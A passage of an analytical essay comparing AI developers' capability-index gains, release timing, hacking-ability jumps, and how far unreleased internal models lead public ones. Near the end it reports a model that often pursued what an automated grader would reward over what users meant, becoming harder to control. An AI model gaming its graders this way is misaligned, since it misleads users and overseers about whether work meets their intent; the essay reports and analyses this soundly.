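| xAI | 6 | 3.7 | 8.3 (Grok 3) | 97 | 5 |
| Meta | 7 | 4.1 | 19.5 (Muse Spark) | 144 | 3 |
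| Alibaba | 9 | 4.2 | 12.7 (Qwen2-72B) | 93 | 10 |
| Moonshot | 4 | 4.2 | 6.3 (Kimi K3) | 85 | 5 |
| Mistral | 7 | 6.3 | 7.2 (Medium 3.5) | 98 | 1 |

Every developer's median step is larger than the industry's 1.96. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, beat Google's previous best by 7.2 points but the industry record by only 2.8, because OpenAI's models had filled most of the gap in the meantime.

Missing scores exaggerate some of these steps. Epoch has no score for the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, or for Mistral Large 3, from December 2025. The counts also begin in different years, so close comparisons between companies are unwise. Still, frequent releases don't guarantee small steps. Alibaba released models on twice as many days as Moonshot, but the two had the same median gain. Many of Alibaba's releases were smaller or cheaper versions that did not outscore its best model.

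Meta's jump was by far the largest. Muse Spark scored 19.5 points more than Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released a year earlier. That is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Muse Spark did not set an industry record, because GPT-5.4 Pro was already six points higher.

Such a jump matters more for some of OpenAI's reasons for incremental release than for others. The public had already had some time to adjust, because it had been using models about as capable as Muse Spark for nearly five months. But Meta had released no intermediate model whose use it could study, and although it could read about its rivals' incidents, it couldn't inspect their logs.

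Google may have made another large jump in the autumn of 2026. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, about nine points above the best Google model in the September data, though changes to the index or a release in between may account for part of the difference.

Many people also use a weaker model than a company's best. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant 12 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, and it scored 18 points lower. Switching between the two was a bigger step than any new record has been.

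### Competition or caution

OpenAI's theory recommends small steps, but a competitive market would produce them too. A company that waits until it has a large improvement risks losing customers to a rival that releases a smaller one sooner.

The timing of the releases fits competition better than safety as a motive. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, during which OpenAI released updated versions but none that scored higher. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If OpenAI had been taking small, regular steps for safety, it would probably have taken some during the year when it had no close rival. This isn't conclusive, since OpenAI may have had nothing better to release.

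The o1 models are the best evidence that early release made the steps smaller. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. Had it waited for the full model, the public would have seen one jump of 12.7 points instead of two of about six. But the preview also let OpenAI claim a breakthrough three months sooner, and we can't tell from the scores which motive mattered more.

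### Equal gains and unequal danger

Epoch warns that equal gains on a linear index do not necessarily mean equal gains in everything else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor, and Anthropic put it on general sale. Claude Fable 5 scored 7.5 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but this gain came with a large increase in hacking ability. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview, a close relative of Fable 5, had produced about 90 times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6.

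The effects also appeared outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Part of that increase must be because more people were looking for flaws. Still, the highest index score among publicly released models rose by less than one point that month.

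A higher average can also hide a lower score in one subject. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, but Lee gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, the subject closest to hacking, where Fable 5.1 had 167.

The index also doesn't measure whether a model does what people want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and found that it often pursued what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user meant. A model like that can gain points while becoming harder to control, the reason OpenAI gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

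### How far ahead the unreleased models were

The index dates each step from the public release, but developers have their models earlier. On 25 March 2026, OpenBSD's maintainers fixed a bug that Mythos Preview had found, so Anthropic was using the model by then. Anthropic released Fable 5, the first comparable model it offered to the public, on 9 June. The company and its partners had this level of ability at least 76 days before its ordinary customers did, and probably longer, since the bug had to be found and reported before it was fixed.

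On 25 March the best public model was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55. Epoch's table has no score for Mythos Preview, but if it was about as capable as Fable 5, it was roughly four points ahead, or two typical steps. Anthropic's own version of the index relies mostly on private benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, explains that Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the public ones.

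The length of the wait also depends on what counts as a comparable model. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, 29 days after the OpenBSD fix, and scored within a point of Fable 5 on the general index. By that measure, the wait was about a month. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which a general score does not measure separately.

Unreleased models were sometimes further ahead of public ones in earlier years. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, and it scored 4.4 points above o1. GPT-4 finished training about seven months before its release and scored about 13 points above the models behind ChatGPT. Epoch has no scores for Anthropic's Model 2 or for the internal models described by worried employees in November 2026. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use and release weaker ones, the highest public score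 could keep rising by two points at a time while internal models get further ahead.
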